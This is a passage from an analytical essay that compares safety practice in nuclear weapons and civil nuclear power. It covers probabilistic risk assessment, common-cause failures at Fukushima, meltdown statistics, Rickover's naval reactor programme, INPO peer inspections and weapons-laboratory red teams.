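The prediction has hardly been tested for weapons, because no additional country has acquired them since 2012. One incident does resemble the kind that was feared. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan chose not to retaliate. But both countries had been openly nuclear-armed for 24 years by then. Among the older crises, the Soviet and Turkish ones involved weapons belonging to the two most experienced nuclear powers. Only France was a new nuclear state in political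 turmoil, having exploded its first bomb fourteen months before the generals' revolt.

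## Calculating the chance of a catastrophe

Drell, Shultz and Andreasen predicted that nuclear risks would grow but did not quantify them. Engineers in both sectors try to do so using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a rare accident from smaller failures that happen often enough to count. The Hoover essay's first principle was that such calculations are fallible in both sectors, a claim that is easier to test than most of its argument.

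### Fault trees and event trees

In *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Perspective of QMU*, Garrick reduces probabilistic risk assessment to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Engineers answer them with diagrams called fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, and event trees, which trace a disturbance forward to its possible outcomes.

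Suppose a reactor's pumps rely on two diesel generators when the grid fails. Either generator can run the pumps alone, but both draw fuel from the same tank. The fault tree has "no diesel power" at the top. Below that, an "or" joins two branches, "both generators fail to start" and "the fuel is bad". Below "both generators fail to start", an "and" joins two more branches, one for each generator.

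If failures are independent, probabilities joined by an "and" multiply. If each generator fails to start once in 50 tries, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Small probabilities joined by an "or" add. If the fuel is bad once in 10,000 times, the chance of having no diesel power is 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

The event tree starts with this result and traces what could happen next. For example, the grid might fail once in 20 years and, one time in ten, stay off for longer than the plant's batteries last.

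| Do the diesels run? | Does the grid return in time? | Outcome | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Makes no difference | Core stays cool | Once in 20 years |
| No | Yes | Core stays cool | Once in 44,000 years |
| No | No | Core damage | Once in 400,000 years |

People can measure each number that goes into the final figure, though they couldn't measure the figure itself by watching the plant. They can also use the trees to find possible fixes. Bad fuel accounts for a fifth of the cases without diesel power, and giving each generator a separate tank would prevent most of the cases caused by bad fuel.

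In Garrick's formula, the probability at each branch depends on everything that has happened earlier on the path. For example, an estimated one-in-ten chance of a long power cut may be right after an ordinary fault but far too low after an earthquake.

### From missiles to reactors and back

H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1961 and 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman, a nuclear missile that crews could launch within minutes. The US Air Force was preparing to deploy the missile and wanted to know how it might launch by accident. Boeing, which assembled the missile, extended the method to the whole weapon and later used it on airliners.

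*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites a crude 1966 assessment by the reactor maker General Electric that put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million per year. The company assumed that each of three main subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years, and multiplied the three probabilities. Multiplying them is correct only if nothing can disable all three subsystems together.

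In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the Reactor Safety Study. His team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. A fault tree for an entire reactor would have been unmanageable, so they laid out the accident sequences as event trees and used fault trees to find the probability of each branch. In the final report of 1975, they estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). They expected most melts to kill few people or none, and the report's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

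A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC then announced that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figures for overall risk, as Raju recounts.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 partly restored the study's reputation. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, combined with other failures and operators' mistakes, contributed more to the risk. The accident began with a small leak that the operators misread. The study's totals may have been unreliable, but its ranking of dangers was better than the regulators'. The team's trees for Peach Bottom, however, could not have allowed for the operators who were sleeping on duty there twelve years after the study.

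Engineers and analysts also brought the method back to weapons. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), engineers were using related techniques on the safety features of warheads by the late 1960s, and two analysts published a reliability model of American nuclear command and control in 1985.

In the Sandia comparison of weapons with reactors, Benjamin lists the changes that weapons required. For example, analysts had to adapt fault trees to account for time, because an ordinary fault tree shows whether a part fails but not when, and in a burning bomb the weak link must fail before the barrier does.

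Weapons analysts also had to calculate much more of the physics. Power companies have records of how often pumps fail, but nobody has failure rates for warheads in burning aircraft, so analysts have to work out how hot each part gets and how far it bends in a great many fires and crashes. The calculations must be fast and stay stable even with large time steps.

Random sampling takes about a million trial calculations to hit a one-in-a-million case, so Sandia's programs searched for the dangerous combinations of conditions. *Risk assessment methodologies for nuclear weapons* (1994), an earlier version of the comparison, describes such searches as an addition to random sampling. Two years later, Benjamin presented a new search method that ran quickly on a workstation and seemed likely to find weak points with far fewer calculations.

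### The standards for weapons

In 1955, the US Army considered what chance of an accidental nuclear explosion would be acceptable. Sandia built on its work in a 1957 report, *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*. According to a post published by the Federation of American Scientists, the criterion was that accidental detonations should not be expected to kill more Americans than natural disasters such as floods, hurricanes and earthquakes kill each year.

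Weaver reports that an early Defense Department study set acceptable limits for accidental nuclear explosions by comparing them with natural disasters. The limits were one hydrogen bomb explosion in 100,000 years and one atomic bomb explosion in 125 years. The limit for atomic bombs was presumably looser because they would kill fewer people. A second study estimated that a weapon in storage had a one in ten million chance of exploding during its lifetime. With weapons loaded on aircraft, however, the chance of an explosion within a decade was one in five for hydrogen bombs and 100% for atomic bombs. No such explosion occurred, so at least the estimate for atomic bombs was too pessimistic.

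By the late 1960s different agencies were quoting probabilities that meant different things. Some analysts took the accident as given, while others included the chance of having one. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the matter in 1968 with a letter that set two limits. They apply to nuclear detonations that result from malfunctions before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, an early step in deliberate use:

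- 1 in 10⁹ over the lifetime of each warhead, in the normal conditions of storage and operation.
- 1 in 10⁶ for each accident or other abnormal exposure, such as a fire or a crash.

American weapons must still meet essentially the same limits. Rowan, in a chapter in Ahn and colleagues, stresses that the one-in-a-million figure applies only once an accident has happened, so the overall risk also depends on the number of accidents. When Walske wrote, the United States had roughly 30,000 warheads. If all of them had met his limit for normal conditions, the chance that any would ever go off in those conditions would have been at most about one in 33,000. The 32 Broken Arrows, at one in a million each, would add about the same. Both chances are small, but many of the weapons did not meet the standard, as Fowler's letter of 1974 made clear. The limits also do not cover detonations caused by a crew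 sending the correct signals by mistake or on a mistaken order.

### Two switches and a shared cause

No laboratory can test a switch in millions of realistic crashes to show that it fails less than once in a million times, but designers can put two switches in series and test each one a few thousand times. If each fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, which just meets Walske's limit for accidents.

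Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both switches, such as a fire or a manufacturing fault. These shared failures have a probability of 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵. The other 99% are still independent, so the total is

10⁻⁵ + (0.99 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The pair is eleven times as likely to fail as the simple calculation suggests, and it does not meet the limit. A third identical switch would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. The simple calculation would then give a failure probability of one in a billion, but the true figure would stay at about one in 100,000.

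Engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor. For both switches to fail together as rarely as twice in a million tries, the beta factor would have to be about one in a thousand. Confirming that would require observing thousands of failures, in switches that fail only once in a thousand tries. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) notes that reactor studies usually handle common causes with a single estimated fraction. A modest error in that fraction can affect the result more than all the careful data on individual parts.

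Both sectors have made the mistake of relying on backups that a single event could disable. Strategic Air Command's warning lines all ran through one relay station, and one flood could reach the generators that the owners of Fukushima Daiichi relied on.

### Fukushima

Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency diesel generators, and the tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled twelve of them at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the probability of twelve failing in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹.

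The original designers of Tokyo Electric's Fukushima Daiichi plant planned for a tsunami of about three metres, and the company later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then 6.1. In 2008 its engineers used a government forecast of offshore earthquakes to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the forecast, asked a professional society to study the question and built no new defences in the meantime. They gave the regulator the result on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

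The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. Verma recounts in *Accidents, Paradoxes and the Epistemic Future of Nuclear Policy* that three of the six reactors were running, and all three shut down automatically. The shaking also cut the power lines from outside, and the diesel generators started. So far the plant had responded as its designers intended.

About 50 minutes later a wave some 14 metres high came over ground 10 metres above sea level. It wrecked the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling and flooded the basements where most of the generators and electrical switchboards stood. One generator at Unit 6 survived, and the crew used it to save Units 5 and 6.

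Units 1 and 2 lost even the battery power for their instruments. Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps, but its valves had closed and the operators did not realise it had stopped. Unit 1's fuel began to melt that evening. Unit 3's core melted on 13 March, after its batteries ran down, and Unit 2's on 14 March.

The hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which blew apart the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. Unit 4's reactor held no fuel, but hydrogen from Unit 3 had entered the building through ventilation pipes leading to a chimney the two units shared. It took about ten weeks to confirm that the three cores had largely melted, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*.

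About 165,000 people had to leave their homes. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* reports more than 2,200 deaths among them from stress, exhaustion, hospital closures and suicide. The Japanese government has acknowledged one death from radiation, that of a worker who developed cancer.

Sornette and colleagues point out that reactor studies usually consider one reactor at a time, treat the plant as isolated from its surroundings, and assume a sound safety culture. None of these assumptions held at Fukushima, where the tsunami hit six reactors together, the earthquake and tsunami had damaged roads and power lines across the region, and the company had set aside its own warning.

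*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) identifies another weak assumption, that the event that starts an accident is independent of the state of the safeguards at the time. If such events tend to happen when safeguards are down, the calculated frequency of core damage will be too low. At Fukushima, the tsunami created the need for emergency cooling and also destroyed the means of providing it.

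### Counting core melts

The world's power reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, enough for a rough test of the predictions. The observed accident rate depends on which accidents are included.

| What the count includes | Core melts | Reactor-years | One melt per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, once each | 3 | 20,000 | 6,700 reactor-years |
| The same, with three melts at Fukushima | 5 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
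| Raju's list, to the end of 2012 | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Raju's list, to date | 8 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| Visualizing Energy's list, to 2021 | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 |

Raju also counts the partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. The 1969 accident melted 50 kilograms of fuel, so it is hardly comparable to Chernobyl. Visualizing Energy counts Fukushima as one accident but includes experimental reactors, many of them from the early years. It cautions that the simple division overstates the present risk.

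Other counts fall in between. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers counted one meltdown per 4,600 reactor-years, including Windscale, a military reactor, but not Fukushima. In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one per 3,704 and warned that more than one could happen within a decade. None did, but that is weak evidence against their estimate. With about 440 reactors running, their rate predicts an average of 1.2 meltdowns in ten years and about a 30% chance of none.

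The NRC expects a reactor design to have a calculated core-damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year. Sornette and colleagues give a range of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 for most water-cooled plants. At one in 10,000, the expected number of core melts worldwide to date is two, and the chance of three or more is about one in three, so the three best-known accidents are consistent with that figure. At one in 100,000, the expected number is 0.2 and the chance of three or more is about one in 900, so it is hard to believe that past reactors were that safe.

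The longer lists of accidents fit the predictions less well. Raju's list has six accidents if Fukushima counts as one. The one-in-10,000 figure predicts two, and if it were correct, the chance of six or more would be under 2%. Fukushima should count once in this test because the formula assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. It should count as three when calculating the accident rate per reactor.

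Raju mainly disputes much lower figures from the makers of newer reactors. Westinghouse calculated 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for its AP1000 and Areva 7 × 10⁻⁷ for its EPR, while Indian officials quoted 10⁻⁷ for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Given the accidents so far, Raju puts the probability that the true rate is as low as 10⁻⁷ at about 4 in 10²⁴. He finds it almost impossible to reconcile such figures with the accident record, even if safety has improved exponentially. But the makers were describing new designs, and the accidents all happened in older ones. The record shows that the world's reactors as a whole were never as safe as these figures, but the makers had not claimed they were, and the record is much weaker evidence about the AP1000.

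Researchers disagree about how much the industry has learned. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that the accident rate has fallen since the 1970s, while Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. Both studies criticise the International Atomic Energy Agency for not publishing a historical database of accidents, so researchers have to rely on lists compiled by newspapers and academics.

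Sornette and colleagues used a list of 99 costly incidents and found that their rate fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl. The distribution of costs did not change, and an incident ten times as costly was still only about five times as rare. The risk curves from the era of the Reactor Safety Study fall much more steeply and underestimate the frequency of billion-dollar events by a factor of about a hundred. The industry seems to have improved more at preventing incidents than at stopping them from growing.

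### Thirty-two accidents and no detonation

None of the 32 Broken Arrows that the United States acknowledges caused a nuclear detonation. If each accident had a chance *p* of causing one, the chance that none of the 32 would was (1 − *p*)³², which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.09. At 95% confidence, the record shows only that the chance was below about 9% per accident.

Walske's limit is roughly 90,000 times stricter. To support it in the same way, the military would need about three million accidents without a detonation.

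The calculation treats all the accidents as alike, but some involved early bombs whose nuclear material was kept separate, so they did not test the later designs. If half of the 32 were of this kind, excluding them raises the limit from 9% to 17%. Counting more mishaps lowers the limit. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained an official record of at least 700 significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968, involving about 1,250 weapons. If each weapon counts as a separate trial, the limit drops to about one in 400, but many of those mishaps put little strain on the weapon.

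Soon after Walske's letter, Sandia's safety department also concluded that there had been too few accidents to produce useful statistics. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said of the Challenger disaster that in Russian roulette a safe first shot "is little comfort for the next".

### Can anyone verify the numbers?

John Downer of the University of Bristol studies how regulators assess dangerous technology. In *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster*, he argues that nobody can calculate the reliability that reactors need, and that a shortage of data is only part of the problem. He also argues that reactors are probably much less reliable than the official figures suggest.

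Regulators cannot use testing to confirm that a reactor's chance of melting down is very low. Showing with 95% confidence that a type of reactor melts down less than once in a million years of operation would take three million reactor-years without a meltdown, or almost 7,000 years of running the world's entire fleet. Regulators must therefore rely on a model, and they cannot check whether it includes every important way a reactor can fail.

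Aviation regulators demand similarly tiny probabilities, and airliners achieve them. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that this does not vindicate the calculations, which are no sounder in aviation. Airliners are reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from an enormous amount of flying, including the crashes. Reactors are few and varied by comparison, and nobody would accept enough meltdowns to learn from them in the same way.

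Downer's *Disowning Fukushima* (2013) examines why people still trusted risk calculations after the disaster. It argues that the usual accounts let the experts who assess risk treat the disaster as somebody else's failure. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists typical reactions to an accident abroad: we don't build our reactors that way, we don't run them that way, or we understand the physics. Any of these may be true, but treating every accident as an exception means that accidents can't count as evidence against the method of calculating risk.

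Downer and Raju both also point to liability, since the industry wants legal limits on what it would have to pay after an accident. Areva put the chance of a large release from an EPR at 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ per year. If such a release cost $190 billion, roughly the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, the expected cost would be about $15,000 a year, which any power company could afford. Wanting limits therefore suggests that the industry doubts its own figures, but does not prove it. An insurer would have to keep a vast sum available however small the chance of paying out, and American law has limited liability since 1957, before anyone had calculated such figures.

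Engineers who use the method often agree that its totals are doubtful. Sornette and colleagues write that specialists long ago stopped treating the totals as the true risk, and use the studies mainly as a basis for technical discussion between regulators, designers and operators. Garrick thinks the most important result is often the detailed causes of the risk, which managers can use to decide what to fix, and the ranking in the Reactor Safety Study supports his view.

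This is a good reason to keep doing the calculations, but a ranking can also be wrong. If every probability is too low by the same factor, the order of the dangers stays the same, but a single badly underestimated danger will appear near the bottom of the list. An analyst who expected no tsunami higher than six metres would have ranked flooding at Fukushima far below pump failures. If the totals are only a basis for discussion, it is odd that regulators require designs to keep them below set limits. According to the World Nuclear Association, European regulators prefer to examine a plant's backup equipment, though they also require the calculations.

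Weapons engineers have less evidence to check their risk estimates against than reactor engineers do, because the kind of failure they most fear has never happened. The organisations that build and deploy the weapons also assess their safety each year. Rowan observes that such assessors have an interest in finding the risk low, although outside experts review some of the work.

### The chance of nuclear war

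Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, has tried to extend risk assessment from accidents to nuclear war. He accepts that reactor methods do not transfer directly. A pump either works or fails, but a crisis can be more or less dangerous, and it is often hard to say which of two was worse. Human decisions also play a much larger part.

Hellman argues that partial failures contain useful information. Concorde had no fatal accidents and looked like the safest airliner in the world until one crashed near Paris in July 2000. A tyre burst, the pieces broke open a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank, so an analyst could have seen the danger before the crash. Hellman treats the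 Cuban missile crisis and other close calls as similar first steps towards a war.

Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1% per year, to the nearest factor of ten. He starts with rates that are clearly too high or too low, such as 1% per day and one in a million per year, and narrows the range until he can no longer easily rule anything out. At 1% per year, a child born today would have a better than even chance of experiencing a nuclear war in an 85-year life. Hellman starts the era of deterrence in 1955, and the 71 years since then without a nuclear war rule out only rates above about 4% per year.

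The estimated chance of nuclear war depends heavily on the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Spread over the 66 years that Hellman considered, those odds average between 0.5% and 0.8% per year. But they were a participant's guess, and nobody can rerun the crisis to test it.

The Federation of American Scientists' post on the 1957 Sandia report applies the natural-disaster criterion to a full-scale nuclear war. The acceptable risk is then about 0.0005% per year, or once in 200,000 years, which is 2,000 times lower than Hellman's estimate of the actual risk. Even if his estimate is a hundred times too high, the risk would still be too high by the standard Sandia once proposed for accidents.

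The National Academies judged that Hellman's approach merits further investigation but is not a probabilistic risk assessment, and that nobody has tested it widely. In their view, the main difficulties are listing the ways a war could start and estimating their probabilities with almost no data. Unlike a pump, an opponent also reacts to what the other side does. An earlier academies report, which Rowan cites, advised against relying on probabilistic risk assessment to improve security at American weapons sites, because analysts could not estimate the probability of attacks well.

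The National Academies are more hopeful about narrower questions, such as whether the communications in a nuclear command system work as intended, or how quickly a material in a warhead degrades. These questions resemble the problems Watson devised the fault tree to solve, and people can test at least some of the parts.

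## Safety practices that have moved between the two sectors

Fault trees and the first methods for calculating human error began in nuclear weapons work and later spread to power stations. Several practices for building, running and inspecting nuclear plants have also moved between the sectors, some of them from power to weapons. If a borrowed practice works, the two sectors probably share the weakness it corrects. But organisations usually change the practices they borrow and introduce other reforms at the same time, so it is hard to tell what worked. In *Philosophical Approaches to Safety for High Hazard Facilities*, Brown and Takahashi (2018) compared how engineers handle safety in nuclear weapons, power plants, rocket launches and four other hazardous fields. They thought that exchanging information helps, but one field's method may not be the best for another.

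### Defence in depth at Hanford

In 1942 the chemical company DuPont agreed to build the plants that would make plutonium for the first atomic bombs, most of them at Hanford in Washington State. Nobody had run a large reactor before, so DuPont's engineers relied on their experience with chemical plants. According to Blandford and May, they put several independent barriers between the workers and the radioactive material, and made backups and variety among the safety systems a formal part of reactor design. This is the origin of defence in depth, the use of successive barriers so that no single failure releases radioactive material.

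Hanford's B Reactor, which started up in September 1944, had three ways to stop the chain reaction. Operators could push in horizontal control rods, a separate set of vertical rods could drop in by gravity, and as a last resort a boron solution could pour into the core. Electric pumps supplied the cooling water, with steam-driven pumps and raised tanks as backup. DuPont's engineers also added a generous margin of some 500 fuel tubes to the 1,500 or so the physicists had wanted. Within hours of the reactor reaching high power, the chain reaction died out because xenon was absorbing neutrons, and the reactor could run properly only with fuel in the extra tubes.

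Hanford's safety layers were tested on a small scale in March 1945, when a Japanese balloon bomb struck a power line and briefly interrupted the site's electricity supply. The reactors shut down safely and took about three days to return to full power.

Hanford's other protection was distance. The government had cleared two small towns to make room for the site. Power companies wanted to build near their customers, so civil designers replaced much of the distance with a strong, airtight containment building. An early one was a steel sphere 225 feet across at West Milton, New York, which enclosed a prototype submarine reactor. The barriers in a modern power plant are therefore the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor vessel and its pipes, and the containment building. The weapons side never adopted containment buildings of the civil kind for its plutonium reactors at Hanford and at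 Savannah River in South Carolina, some of which ran into the late 1980s.

At Three Mile Island half the core melted and the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, which is the best evidence that the extra barrier works. Defence in depth works less well against floods, because water can get past several barriers at once. In December 1999 a storm drove the Gironde estuary over the sea walls of Le Blayais, a French plant with four reactors. Its owner, Électricité de France, had planned to raise the walls but delayed the work. The site lost most of its outside power, and at Unit 1 the water disabled one of two pairs of pumps in an essential cooling system, though the other pair kept working. Électricité de France spent seven years reviewing its flood defences and about €110 million improving them, but Blandford and May could not tell what other countries had learned.

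In June 2011, the Missouri River rose to within about two feet of the top of the flood defences at the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told the owner to protect the plant to a level five feet higher, which the owner had disputed for a time.

Blandford and May conclude that Fukushima had too little defence in depth against tsunamis, and that the principle did not fail. This fairly describes a plant with its switchboards in the basement, but no accident could refute the argument, because after any disaster one can say there was one barrier too few. Defence in depth is a useful design habit, but engineers cannot use it to decide which flood to plan for.

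### Rickover's naval reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982. His first submarine, the *Nautilus*, first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could order a reactor as its customer and approve it as a civilian official. He told Congress in 1974 that he was responsible for a ship "from the very beginning to the very end". Blandford and May contrast this with the power companies of the time, whose executives left others to run the nuclear plants.

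His rules covered people as much as machines:

- **Training.** Rickover personally interviewed the officers who applied. Those he accepted spent about six months in the classroom and six more running a prototype reactor on land, and outside examiners regularly tested whole crews at sea.
- **Responsibility.** One named person answered for each piece of work. Rickover held that someone could share responsibility with others without reducing their own portion.
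- **Reporting.** Captains wrote to his headquarters about reactor problems, including small ones. His own representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported to him and not to the managers they worked beside.

American naval reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a known meltdown or a release that harmed the public. This record is impressive, but it is weak statistical evidence that naval reactors melt down less often than power reactors. If they melted down as often as the world's power reactors, once per 6,700 reactor-years, there would still be about a 35% chance of no meltdowns in that time.

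The Soviet Navy is a better comparison because it ran a nuclear fleet of similar size for the same purpose. In July 1961 the submarine *K-19* lost coolant from one of its reactors, and eight of the men who improvised a repair died within weeks. In August 1985 a reactor on *K-431* went critical during refuelling near Vladivostok, and the explosion killed ten. The fleet had several other serious accidents. Soviet designers took more technical risks and worked to harsher deadlines, so training and reporting do not explain all of the difference. Still, judging by these two fleets, technology alone probably does not determine how often a reactor fails.

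The US Army's reactor programme also contrasts with Rickover's. An accident at the Army's SL-1 reactor killed three men in 1961, at the same Idaho testing station as Rickover's first prototype.

The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, with 228 men. Neither loss is generally attributed to a reactor accident, but the *Thresher*'s reactor probably played a part. The usual account is that a pipe burst during a deep dive, the reactor shut down automatically, and the submarine had too little power to drive itself to the surface. Rickover afterwards shortened the restart procedure. His engineers had met a version of the always/never problem that weapon designers face, because an automatic shutdown that protects a reactor on land may kill a submarine's crew.

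The Navy's reactor safety system also deteriorates over time, as any other does. In October 2007, weeks after a bomber mistakenly carried nuclear weapons from Minot, the Navy removed the captain of the submarine *Hampton* because sailors had skipped daily checks on the chemistry of the reactor's water and falsified the records. Exam cheating at the Navy's reactor training site in Charleston had also begun by then.

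### What the Navy passed to the power companies

Rickover himself brought many of these practices to civilian nuclear power. He directed construction of the first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which began producing electricity in December 1957. Its pressurised water reactor was developed from a design for an aircraft carrier, and most of the world's power reactors are now of this type. Power companies also hired thousands of people trained by the Navy.

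Civil plants that hired naval reactor operators did not acquire the rest of the navy's safety system. All four men in the control room when the accident at Three Mile Island began had served on naval reactors. They cut back the cooling water because they feared overfilling the pressuriser, a fear that came partly from their naval training. That caution made sense in a submarine, where the reactor has perhaps a tenth of the power of a civil one or less. It therefore produces far less decay heat, and losing some water is less urgent. The same habit was dangerous at Three Mile Island, where the men also lacked the support of Rickover's headquarters, which collected reports of stuck valves and warned every ship.

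The model has other limits. Rickover had one customer, a few standard designs and the power to choose his crews. He did not have to sell electricity or explain a long shutdown to shareholders. Much of the accident record is secret, so nobody outside the government can check it in detail. Rickover's office also designed, approved and supervised its own reactors, the combination of duties that Congress had found unsatisfactory in the Atomic Energy Commission. It is not obvious why this worked for his office, but one reason may be that the office did not command the ships, so it could hold one in port without failing at its own job. A 1982 order, which Congress later made permanent, gives the director an eight-year term, longer than most admirals or politicians stay in one post.

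### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After Three Mile Island, the President's Commission found that power companies did not learn from each other's mishaps, and that a mass of regulations had led operators to think a plant was safe if it complied with them. Brown and Takahashi describe the same reliance on compliance at Sandia, where an accident on a rocket-sled track happened despite hundreds of pages of safety documents.

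The companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*. He brought the Navy's insistence on training, self-criticism and correcting small faults, but he did not have Rickover's power to give orders. INPO belongs to the companies it inspects, so it needed another way to get them to comply.

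The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies on peer pressure. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, observing and interviewing people at work. The team deals separately with workers, managers and senior executives, which Blandford and May think is a large part of INPO's success. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It does not publish the grades, but the chief executives learn how they compare with each other and want to avoid ranking last.

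A poor grade is expensive as well as embarrassing. American nuclear companies insure each other through a mutual fund, so each helps pay for the others' accidents, and a plant with a poor grade pays a higher premium. Blandford and May add that financiers use the grades to judge power companies' shares, so some outsiders evidently know the grades even though they are not published. They defend keeping the grades private by arguing that people criticise each other more frankly in private. Incidents and operating results remain public.

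INPO's inspectors had criticised Peach Bottom for years, yet it took a tip to the NRC to expose the sleeping operators. In early 1988 INPO told the company's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the whole industry and that senior management was to blame, a step the NRC could hardly have taken. The chairman and the president soon left. Blandford and May count the unnoticed hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse as a failure of INPO as well as of the owner and the NRC.

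American nuclear plants improved after 1979. They generated about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year in 1980, 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000 and 91% in 2010. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, several of the worst plants closed, and from the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made idle days more expensive. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram attribute a 10% improvement in operating efficiency to competition and to mergers between owners. But most of the fall in unplanned shutdowns came before the markets opened, when INPO was pressing companies to reduce them, so INPO probably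 caused a good share of it. Fewer shutdowns also save money, so the figures do not show whether peer pressure works as well for safety measures that cost money and save none.

After Chernobyl, power companies in other countries wanted a global version of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Like INPO, WANO sends teams of peers to inspect plants, but it did not adopt INPO's financial incentives. Blandford and May found in 2012 that it lacked real authority and mainly shared information. Tokyo Electric was a member, yet it did not share its tsunami calculation for nearly three years. WANO has since widened its inspections to cover emergency planning and some aspects of design, but it still cannot attach financial consequences to a bad grade.

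### Red teams for weapons

The weapons laboratories' closest equivalent to peer inspection is the "red team", a group of experts assigned to find faults in someone else's assessment. The Hoover Institution essay compares the two practices. Since 2002 American law has required the heads of the three weapons laboratories to use red teams when they judge each year whether each type of warhead is safe and reliable. Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear parts of warheads, so each has rivals who understand its work and have some motive to find mistakes.

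INPO's inspectors watch how people run a plant, while red teams mostly examine designs, test results and calculations. A red team would have had no reason to visit the storage shelters at Minot. Warheads are also uninsured, so a critical finding costs the laboratory no money unless officials act on it.

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of the US nuclear arsenal. They were worried about the newest submarine missile, the Trident II, because its W88 warheads sat close to rocket fuel that could detonate and contained an explosive more sensitive to fire and impact than the type in many newer weapons. The physicists had access to secret data, high standing and the committee's backing. The Navy and the laboratories nevertheless kept the design, since changing it would have cost a great deal and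 reduced the missile's performance, and a later refurbishment again used the more sensitive type of explosive. That may have been a defensible decision, because a missile inside a submarine is much less exposed to crashes than a bomb on an aircraft, but it was left to the weapon's owners. When the NRC finds a similarly serious fault in a power plant, it can keep the plant shut until the owner fixes it.

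### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to bring oversight of the weapons plants closer to that of civil nuclear power. The Department of Energy had been supervising its own safety while producing materials for the arsenal. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl eroded public trust, and officials and lawmakers came to doubt that the department could keep its weapons plants safe without independent oversight. The state of the old plutonium reactors, which lacked containment buildings, strengthened the case for it.

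The weapons sector adopted the civilian sector's idea of an outside body of technical experts, but did not give that body the power to license plants or punish their owners. The president appoints the five members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board with the Senate's consent. Its staff of about 110 oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, and it keeps inspectors permanently at five of those sites. The Board does not cover naval reactors or weapons in military hands, so the Minot flight was outside its remit.

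If the Board finds a danger, it sends the energy secretary a formal recommendation and publishes it. The secretary must answer in writing but may refuse. Congress relied on publicity and the members' reputations to make refusal awkward, and it feared that a stronger regulator might shut down plants needed for the arsenal.

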